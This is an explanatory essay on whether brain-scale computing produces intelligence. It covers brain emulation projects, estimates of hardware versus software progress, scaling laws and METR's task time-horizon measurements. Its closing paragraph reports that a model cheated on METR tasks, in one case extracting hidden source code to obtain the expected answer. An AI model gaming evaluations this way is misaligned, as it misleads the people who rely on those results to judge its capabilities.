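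No machine became intelligent on reaching the estimated speed of the brain. Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure and continued to be used for physics calculations. Few people had thought that speed alone would be enough. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines, and Sandberg's version allowed 30 years for writing the program.

A better test compares Bostrom's hardware dates with his date for the software. He offered "a wild guess: something like fifteen years" for neuroscientists to learn the brain's basic principles well enough to put them into a computer, which meant about 2012. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the question of which biological details a faithful copy needs as unresolved. Bostrom's hardware dates were right to within a few years, but his date for the neuroscience was wrong by more than a decade, as someone who raised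 the software objection would have expected. By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

Simulations of mammal brains are now limited by memory and the links between chips, rather than by speed, as Bostrom expected. The web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) puts a human-scale simulation at 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. One H100 matches the brain's speed by Carlsmith's estimate, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least 12,500 would be needed to hold the simulation. These figures are uncertain too. For a mouse brain, the full report gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the web summary gives 50 to 100 times as much.

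### A lifetime of training

All the figures so far are for running a mind that already exists. Making one takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

For a rough human equivalent, treat the first 30 years of life as one long training run. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's best guess for the brain the total is:

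10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

AI developers passed this in about 2022. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of a lifetime. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, has 540 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 780 billion pieces of text, most of them words or parts of words. Training takes about six operations per number for each piece of text:

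6 × 5.4 × 10¹¹ × 7.8 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it performs between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP over a lifetime. Third-party estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 above the top of that range.

PaLM's training used two and a half human lifetimes' worth of computing, yet PaLM was plainly not the equal of an educated adult. It also learned much less efficiently. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in 30 years, and PaLM's training text was more than a thousand times longer. The person also has eyes and hands, and starts with a brain whose layout evolved over a very long time. A human lifetime of computing is therefore a rough yardstick, and reaching it doesn't guarantee any particular result.

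The yardstick, however, somewhat weakens the dates in the table as evidence. At its 2005 speed, Blue Gene/L would have needed about 120 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Its owners could not have trained even a perfect learning program to adulthood in their lifetimes, so part of what looked like a lack of software in 2005 was a lack of hardware.

### A worm and a fly

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the clearest case of sufficient hardware and a missing program. It is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. An ordinary home computer has more than enough power to simulate a network of that size.

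OpenWorm, a project run largely by volunteers, set out in 2011 to simulate a whole worm in software, from the channels that let charged particles through its cell membranes up to its behaviour. The simulated worm can crawl. In the version the team described in 2018, signals went from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm could not sense its own movements. Finding food, seeking a comfortable temperature and learning were still goals. Stephen Larson, who led the project for many years, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the behaviour that the worm's nervous system produces.

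The most advanced successor that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It uses OpenWorm's models of individual cells and connects the senses, neurons and body in a loop. The worm zigzags through simulated water towards an attractive chemical, in real time. But the model has 136 neurons instead of the real worm's 302, and this zigzag movement is the only behaviour it simulates.

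The wiring diagram leaves out a great deal, which helps explain why progress looks poor after 40 years with it. It shows the connections but not most of the cells' electrical properties, and BAAIWorm's builders could check only five of their simulated neurons against direct recordings. When Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs, signals often did not flow as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals called neuropeptides that reach cells they do not touch. No simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

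Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modeling the worms' biology. The networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Hanson replied to Allen and Greaves that people can copy a system without understanding it if they keep all the details. The worm shows that a wiring map is not a complete copy, but it does not refute Hanson, since nobody has ever had all the details of a worm. Biologists lack measurements, so more processors would not help.

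Work on fruit flies supports this reading, because it sped up once better data arrived. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a simulation with very simple neurons that add up their inputs and fire when the total is high enough. They took the strength of each connection from the map and tuned only one number, the overall effect of a synapse, so that tasting sugar activated a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

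They then used the model to predict what would happen when they switched particular neurons on or off, mostly in the circuits for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. Of the 164 predictions they could compare with experiments, 91% were correct. This summary of the result comes from the 2025 report, which Philip Shiu also co-wrote, but the test is a good one because it checked the predictions against real flies.

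The simulation has large gaps. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated, and it lacks the slower chemical signals and a body. Lappalainen and colleagues dealt with unknown connection strengths differently. They built a model from the wiring of part of the fly's visual system, about 45,000 neurons, and trained it on film clips to detect motion, as an engineer would train an artificial network. Its neurons came to respond most strongly to the same directions of movement as their counterparts in real flies. Another group has since connected this visual system to a simulated fly body, which can follow another fly around. Nobody has yet built a digital fly that does everything a real one does, but hardware is not the difficulty here either. One graphics chip can simulate an insect's entire nervous system, and *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025)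 reports a version for Intel's brain-inspired chips.

### From Blue Brain to 86 billion neurons

Work on mammals, by contrast, started with big computers and very little wiring data. The Swiss university EPFL and IBM launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005. They aimed to build an accurate replica of one column of cortex within two or three years, with 10,000 neurons modeled in detail, and later to replicate the entire brain. In 2009 the project's director, Henry Markram, said that building a human brain was possible within ten years.

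Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in this much detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, but scaling up the column's requirement to 10¹¹ neurons gives ten times that. He hoped that success would give hard evidence of an upper limit on the computing needed for human intelligence.

The project ran until the end of 2024. Its last major model covers part of a young rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. That is far more than one column, but a human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons. The model was useful to neuroscientists because it reproduced the spontaneous activity of real cortex and the results of several laboratory experiments.

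Without a wiring map, the team had placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected those that came close enough to each other, and removed connections until the density looked right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this yields a brain realistic only in a statistical sense. Quite different settings of the neurons and synapses can also produce the same activity, so a match with experiments does not prove that the model works as a rat's cortex does.

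Markram's idea of simulating a human brain also led to a much larger project, the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded. It began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its direction and management, and its organisers then moved away from the original goal. The project ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain, though it left brain atlases, data and shared computing services.

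Since then, size has largely stopped being the obstacle:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum on the K computer (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Resting activity and an eye-movement reflex, 578 times slower than real time |
| Digital Twin Brain on 14,012 graphics chips (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Signals similar to brain scans, at least 65 times slower than real time |
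| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Detailed neurons across a whole cortex |
| CerebroSim on LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Firing patterns meant to resemble rest and epilepsy |

The mouse simulation has far fewer neurons than the others because it models each one in much more detail. It used 145,728 of the processors in Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and ran at about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly 2% of the speed that Carlsmith gives for the machine.

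The largest simulation, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen whose peak speed is about 27 times Bostrom's high estimate for the brain. It achieved 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak. Much of the processors' work is moving data, and the simulated neurons send huge numbers of messages averaging 357 bytes over a network that works best with messages of several thousand bytes. So a computer whose peak speed is far above the estimates for the brain may still have trouble simulating one.

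The more serious problem is that the model's synapses are unrealistic. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each place and how strongly to connect different regions. They had no finer data, so they drew the strengths of individual synapses at random. These strengths never change, so the simulated brain cannot learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because biologists do not know enough about how it works across the whole brain.

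CerebroSim saves memory by not storing synapses. When a neuron fires, the program feeds the same starting number into a random-number generator and produces the same connections again. In one test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. The method works only because no particular synapse holds anything worth keeping. In a living brain, much of what a person has learned lies in the strengths of the synapses, so CerebroSim lacks that knowledge even though it has the right number of parts.

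In December 2023, Western Sydney University announced DeepSouth, a computer for simulating networks of neurons that communicate in brief pulses. The university planned to switch it on in April 2024 and said it would perform 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, which it compared with the estimated rate of the human brain. DeepSouth was meant to be a fast, energy-efficient research tool, and its users would still have to supply a network to run on it.

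Neuroscientists at Germany's Jülich Research Centre want to simulate a network the size of the human cortex, about 20 billion neurons, on JUPITER, Europe's first computer to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) addresses the problem of building such large networks across many chips, but does not provide a map of anyone's cortex.

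Most of the builders of these simulations wanted to study disease or test their computers, not create AI, but their projects come close to a direct test of whether brain-scale hardware is enough to produce intelligence. The models with 86 billion neurons and invented wiring can't hold a conversation or solve a puzzle, and adding processors would not change that. A fly model with real wiring can predict which neurons make a fly eat, though it has only 127,400 neurons.

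### Other ways to get the software

Copying a human brain properly is still a long way off. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see the synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains some 16,000 cells, only 104 of which had been fully checked by people at the initial release. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of the cost of mapping a mouse's brain: $200 million to $300 million for the images and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons. AI is quickly reducing the cost of the corrections, but recording the activity of every neuron in a living human brain may never be possible.

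The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a full emulation of the human brain a few decades away. Paul Allen, who founded the institute, was pessimistic on this narrow question, and his view has held up well because hardware did not remove the need for years of slow work on the brain.

None of this shows that people have to copy the brain to get intelligent software. Developers built language models without a map of any brain and without the science of cognition that Allen asked for. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls modern AI designs fundamentally different from brain emulations, despite the similar vocabulary. In 2000, Bostrom described copying the brain as one way to get the software, and added that a method nobody had thought of yet might be faster.

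In his 1998 essay, Bostrom discussed backpropagation, which trains an artificial network by tracing its errors backwards and adjusting the connections that contributed to them. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well, and that it was biologically unrealistic. Developers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of connections.

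## How much of AI's progress came from hardware and how much from software

Backpropagation was already an old method when developers began training huge networks with it, so faster machines must account for some of what those networks can do. The software objection is strong if faster hardware is of little use without new ideas, and weaker the more developers can do with that hardware and a few old ideas.

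In a talk about the future of software, Vinge (2005) gave a half-joking law that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, which he called "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law." The law is a testable form of the objection that hardware is not enough.

Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) describes what people would notice if nobody ever managed to "do the software". Big projects would fail more and more spectacularly, buyers would lose interest in faster chips, and software engineers would still write the programs. Vinge imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

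### Vinge's symptoms in 2026

Demand for hardware is the easiest symptom to check. Vinge thought that if no program could exploit faster chips, buyers would stop wanting them and manufacturers would slow down, so Moore's law would fail before chips reached a physical limit. Demand has instead grown. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double the figure of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Buyers can be wrong, and part of this money is a bet on software that does not exist yet, but they are spending as though they still expect to use faster chips.

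Failing projects are harder to judge, because large software projects have always been prone to failure. In 2005, for example, the FBI abandoned a case-management system after spending about $170 million. Vinge meant failures that come from trying to exploit more hardware. AI had something like that in late 2024, when headlines declared that scaling was dead. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then disappointed many people in February 2025, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts. But OpenAI did not give up. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. It got 18 months of gains by putting more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

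The symptom about engineers is partly present. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but people still direct the work. In the same 2005 talk, Vinge also suggested signs in software that the Singularity was near, one of which was programming as "an exercise in training/teaching". That is a fair description of how developers make a language model. They write a program that trains a neural network, and the training determines what the network can do.

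### Holding the task fixed

Separating the contributions of hardware and software requires a task that stays the same while both improve, such as training OpenAI's GPT-2. The largest version cost roughly $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach breaks down the saving. Better hardware made each operation about ten times cheaper. Karpathy also needed about a third as many operations because he used better text and repeated it less. The remaining factor of a little over two came mostly from keeping the chips busier. Hardware therefore contributed about tenfold and software about sevenfold, although Gundlach warns that some of the underlying figures could be off by a factor of four.

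Most studies measure computing in operations instead of dollars, so that chip prices don't affect the measurement. If a result took 1,000 units of computing one year and 500 the next, software became twice as efficient. Software here includes the training data.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), was an early comparison of gains from hardware and software. It covered logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Software gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. Chess programs had improved by about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about three-quarters of the available game points. Hardware seemed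 responsible for about half of that improvement. Some planning programs doubled in speed every year, while programs for logic problems gained only 5 to 15% a year in competitions. Grace cautioned that people tend to collect data on problems where progress is fast, so her figures are probably optimistic.

Chess allows a more direct test, because old programs still run. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the blogger hippke (2021) played Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, against the modern Stockfish 13 on the same rented server. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. From this result, hippke estimated that a machine about 200 times faster had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points. The gap between Rebel on a 1994 PC and Stockfish on a 2020 one was 1,215 points, so hardware explains 23% of it and software 77%. But when hippke compared versions of Stockfish from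 2013 and 2021, hardware explained about half of the gap.

The reverse experiment slows a new program down to the speed of old machines. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* finds that Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997, three years later than *Measuring hardware overhang* had estimated. The programs actually available did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so better software could have achieved it about nine years earlier.

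The slowed-down Stockfish also shows why the split between hardware and software depends on the period. When it went from examining 4,300 positions per move to 8,500, its rating rose by 335 points. The doubling from 8.7 million to 17.5 million added only 14 points, whereas under Vinge's law every doubling adds the same amount. An unchanged chess program soon gains little from faster machines, and new programs kept the ratings climbing.

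### From images to language

Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI applied the method to modern AI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained a series of image-recognition networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom. By 2019 the best of them needed 44 times less computing. Software efficiency had doubled every 16 months, while chips became only 11 times better under Moore's law over the same seven years.

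They thought 44 was too low because the figure leaves out the progress made by AlexNet itself. No earlier program could do what AlexNet did, so nobody knows how much computing the older methods would have needed. All such studies have this problem with any program that is the first to do something.

The computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, whereas Moore's law alone would have given an eightfold increase. Most of the growth came from developers buying more chips, choosing chips better suited to the work and running them for longer. "Hardware" in these comparisons therefore mainly means spending, which was missing from the hardware argument.

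For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They did not retrain them. They fitted an equation to how well the models predicted standard collections of text:

error = A / (size × e^(at))^α + B / (data × e^(bt))^β

Size is the number of adjustable values in the network, data is the amount of training text, and t is the time in years. The equation treats software progress as if every model's size and data grew each year without any extra computing. Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months.

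Together, these software gains come to about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade, while computing grew about ten-million-fold. Counted in factors of ten, hardware contributed seven and software a little over four, or about 60% and 40%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts recent growth at about fivefold a year for training compute and two- to sixfold for software efficiency. On the same scale, software's contribution is between 43% and 111% of hardware's, which is close to the range Grace found in older and very different programs.

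### Scaling laws and gains that need size

The equation builds on an observation that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made in 2020: a language model's error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing to train it. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. Error here is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose error falls as computing to the power −0.05, which is about what Kaplan's group measured. For ten times the computing:

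10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

Each tenfold increase in computing reduces the remaining error by about 11%, so halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing.

A better method can shift the curve of error against computing, so that reaching the same error takes, say, half the computing at any scale. It can also make the curve steeper, and then the saving depends on how much computing is used. For example, an old method's error might fall as computing to the power −0.04 and a new one's as computing to the power −0.05, with the two methods equally good at some small scale.

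| Computing for the new method, relative to that scale | Computing the old method needs | Saving |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10× |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 | 100× |

Nobody invents anything between the second row and the third, but software will appear to keep improving to anyone who measures progress against the old method.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this had happened. They took a small modern language model and reversed, one at a time, improvements to how it keeps track of word order, how it stops its internal numbers from growing too large, and how the training program adjusts its connections. They then measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The separate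 savings, including the one from the change of basic design, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but together the improvements saved only a factor of 7.9 because some of them do the same job. Even after adding other studies' estimates for better data and for changes they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

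So they trained models at a range of sizes. The older design, called an LSTM, reads text one piece at a time and carries a running summary along. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can look directly at every earlier piece. In their experiments, the transformer's lead grew from about eightfold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one. They extended the two curves to the scale of a typical notable model of 2023:

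| Change | Computing saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---:|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7× |
| The other improvements together | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The second row refers to a correction of Kaplan's advice to increase the size of networks faster than their training data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the two should grow at the same rate. That correction and the transformer account for 88% of the total, counted in factors of ten. Both bring larger savings in larger training runs. At the scale of a small experiment, software improvements had brought only about a 20-fold gain in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

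The weak part of this estimate is its extrapolation from small models. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the curves must be extended about 100,000-fold in computing to reach 2023 levels. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the total a lot, although the two big changes still accounted for most of it when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25%. They also left out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023.

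If they are roughly right, AI's progress cannot be divided into a hardware share and a software share. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how easily people can mistake one good idea, applied with more and more computing power, for a steady flow of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

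### Better data and the latest estimates

Software progress of 10× a year would mean a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he suggests that much of the gain came from better data, citing *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) by Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the text, choose the mixture carefully and have other models write some of it.

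Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared seven published training recipes and seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on every combination and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the oldest text to the newest saved a factor of 12, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest saved a factor of 3.7.

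The advantage of better data may shrink in larger models, which can learn from data of mixed quality without wasting much of their capacity. Patel and Han also point out that new designs often had goals other than saving computing power. Many of the changes keep training from breaking down when thousands of chips work on one model, and a test on small models doesn't measure that benefit.

The current estimates cover a very wide range:

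| Source | What it measures | Software gain per year |
|---|---|---:|
| Gundlach | A contest to train one small model as fast as possible | 1.6× |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and text together, small models | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, extended to large models | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's guess for all stages of training | 10× (2× to 50×) |

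Some estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method, found anything from 2× to 400×, and called the method quite unreliable. One problem is distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so the benefit of the large model's compute looks like a software gain. These estimates are useful to a company trying to catch up with a rival, but they are weaker evidence of how fast the best models improve.

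Prices allow a check on these estimates without knowing how developers trained their models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Competition between sellers and cheaper hardware account for part of that fall, and software accounts for the remaining factor of about three a year. This figure is for running models rather than training them, but it makes the range of two- to sixfold look more believable than sixtyfold.

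### Whether Vinge's logarithm was right

Vinge was close to right about the error itself. Under the scaling law, every tenfold increase in computing multiplies the error by 0.89, so the logarithm of the error falls linearly with the logarithm of computing. This matches his rule exactly if we measure effectiveness by the logarithm of the error. Models that reason for longer before answering show a similar pattern, with scores usually rising in equal steps each time the amount of reasoning is multiplied by the same factor.

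His rule allows steady progress as long as hardware keeps growing exponentially. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the error falls by about 8% a year, since 5^(−0.05) is about 0.92. A threefold yearly gain from software would increase that to about 13%.

That still sounds modest for a technology that went from clumsy sentences to expert work. Part of the explanation is that the error is an average over all words, and most words say little about ability. Imagine a 500-word solution to a physics problem in which only five words depend on getting the physics right. A weak model gives each of those five a probability of 1%, and a better one gives them 90%. The average error falls by

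(5 / 500) × (ln 0.90 − ln 0.01) ≈ 0.045

If the average was 2.5 before, it has fallen by less than 2%, yet the chance of getting all five words right has risen from practically zero to 59%.

Usefulness also has thresholds. A program that almost works may be useless, and 40 extra Elo points matter much more when they make a machine better than the world champion than when they make it better than a beginner.

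Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted S-shaped curves to the best scores that models achieve at each level of training compute. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On such a curve, a tenfold increase in compute raises scores little at the bottom, a lot in the middle and little again near the top. On four of six tests, curves fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, so newer software had not much raised the best score attainable with the same compute. In mathematics, however, the best scores kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with a software gain of 10× a year in all abilities, and suggest that recent software has helped much more with some abilities than with others.

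So Vinge's logarithm describes the machinery fairly well, but his conclusion that the Singularity might never happen does not follow from it, because equal reductions in error can lead to very unequal gains in what a machine can usefully do.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known reply to the software objection in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first. But general methods, either search or learning, later did better by using far more computing. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because it makes the researchers' hard-won understanding seem unnecessary.

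Sutton's lesson explains why developers could do without the science of cognition that Allen and Greaves asked for. They need to understand how to train a network, which is much easier than understanding a mind, and most of the remaining progress then comes from hardware.

Plentiful hardware also helps researchers find the methods. Gundlach and colleagues note that an idea whose advantage grows with scale can look mediocre in a small experiment, so people without large machines may discard it. Ho observes in Epoch AI's newsletter that training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became important at the scale of GPT-4. Bostrom had a low opinion of backpropagation in 1998, which was reasonable for someone who had seen it only on small networks. By 2005 Vinge was telling programmers that people had worked on neural networks for a long time and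 that "the hardware may be up to the promise".

But computing was not enough by itself. People had to invent the transformer. They also wrote the billions of pages of text used for training, which no amount of hardware could have produced in 2019. Hardware may turn ideas into ability, but finding new ideas has taken more and more people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth of roughly 140% a year in the staff of AI laboratories since the release of ChatGPT. The chip industry has also needed more researchers. Hernandez and Brown quote an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s.

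By a rough estimate, if software had stood still from 2012, developers would have needed about 3,360 times more computing to build a typical notable model of 2023. Computing grew four- or fivefold a year, so this would have meant a delay of five or six years. If hardware had stood still instead and software had improved threefold a year, making up for a ten-million-fold increase in computing would have taken about 15 years, or 34 years at the 1.6-fold rate that Gundlach measured for small models. The slower rate is more realistic, because without growing hardware developers would have missed the efficiency gains that appear only at scale. The estimate of five or six years is probably too short, since an LSTM has to process text in order and cannot easily use thousands of chips at once. Investors might also have stopped paying. Even so, the longer delay without hardware growth favours Sutton's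 view.

### Whether the software followed the hardware

Under the hardware argument, programmers might need 20 or 30 years to write the software after cheap brain-scale computers arrived. Carlsmith's best guess is that those computers arrived in 2022. Four years later, AI systems write software better than most professionals do and prove theorems that mathematicians could not. They are still worse than people at some things, so the software is not complete, but 20 or 30 years looks like a cautious estimate.

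Developers created the program by training it on expensive machines, and the hardware and software improved together. The argument had instead described programmers looking for the right program while a cheap machine stood ready. Anthropic now spends more on computing in three months than a university department could spend in a century. The surplus of idle hardware that Shulman and Sandberg worried about has not built up either, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

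Sandberg was also right in 2010 that a billionfold increase in hardware had done little for machine intelligence. Most AI programs at the time couldn't use that much extra computing power. More hardware made AI much more capable only after researchers had enough training data and networks that kept improving with size. It still helps little where the data are missing, as with the simulated worm.

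## Test scores over time: steady progress or jumps

Test scores are the most direct evidence on whether AI improves slowly, as the gradualness objection assumes, but a single test rarely stays useful long enough to show a trend. Models often score near zero on a new test and near the top a year or two later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations as "outpaced by the progress they were built to measure". To track progress for longer, Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have each built a scale that still works once models have become far better.

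### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only example files as a guide, takes about an hour. Making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

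To get these times, METR paid professionals with about five years of experience to attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of its successful attempts, an average that one very slow person does not distort much. For 21 tasks with no human times, the researchers made their own estimates.

Each model then tried each task about eight times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a falling S-shaped curve to each model's results:

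chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, whatever the value of β.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Its results on the rest varied from one try to the next.

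### What the trend implies

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update with much longer tasks, published in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

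Cutting the doubling time from seven months to four makes a large difference over several doublings. Going from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks takes 5.3 doublings, because 2^5.3 is about 40. That is 37 months at seven months per doubling, and 21 months at four. If AI could do an hour's work when a student started a three-year degree, at the slower rate it could do a week's work at about the time the student graduated. At the faster rate it could do so before the end of the student's second year.

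The 2025 paper extended its trend to tasks that take a working month (167 hours) and projected a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours, reaching a month takes only two more doublings, or seven to eight months at the latest rate.

So far the steps have been fairly regular. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) reviewed a period when developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He had thought this might produce an eight-hour horizon by then. Progress had sped up somewhat, but without a very large jump. On METR's measure, then, AI has advanced step by step, as some people expected, but this has not made progress slow, as some thought it would.

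### How far to trust the figures

The error bars have grown along with the horizons, because a model's failures show where its abilities end, and the newest models fail few of the tasks in METR's older set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She does not take the 12 literally, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the older set. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in early 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while earlier ones changed less (METR, 2026).

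By June, even 38 of METR's hardest software tasks were too easy to establish an upper bound on what Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could do, though the results looked roughly on trend (METR, 2026).

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol the same month and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The horizon METR reports depends heavily on how it counts such runs.

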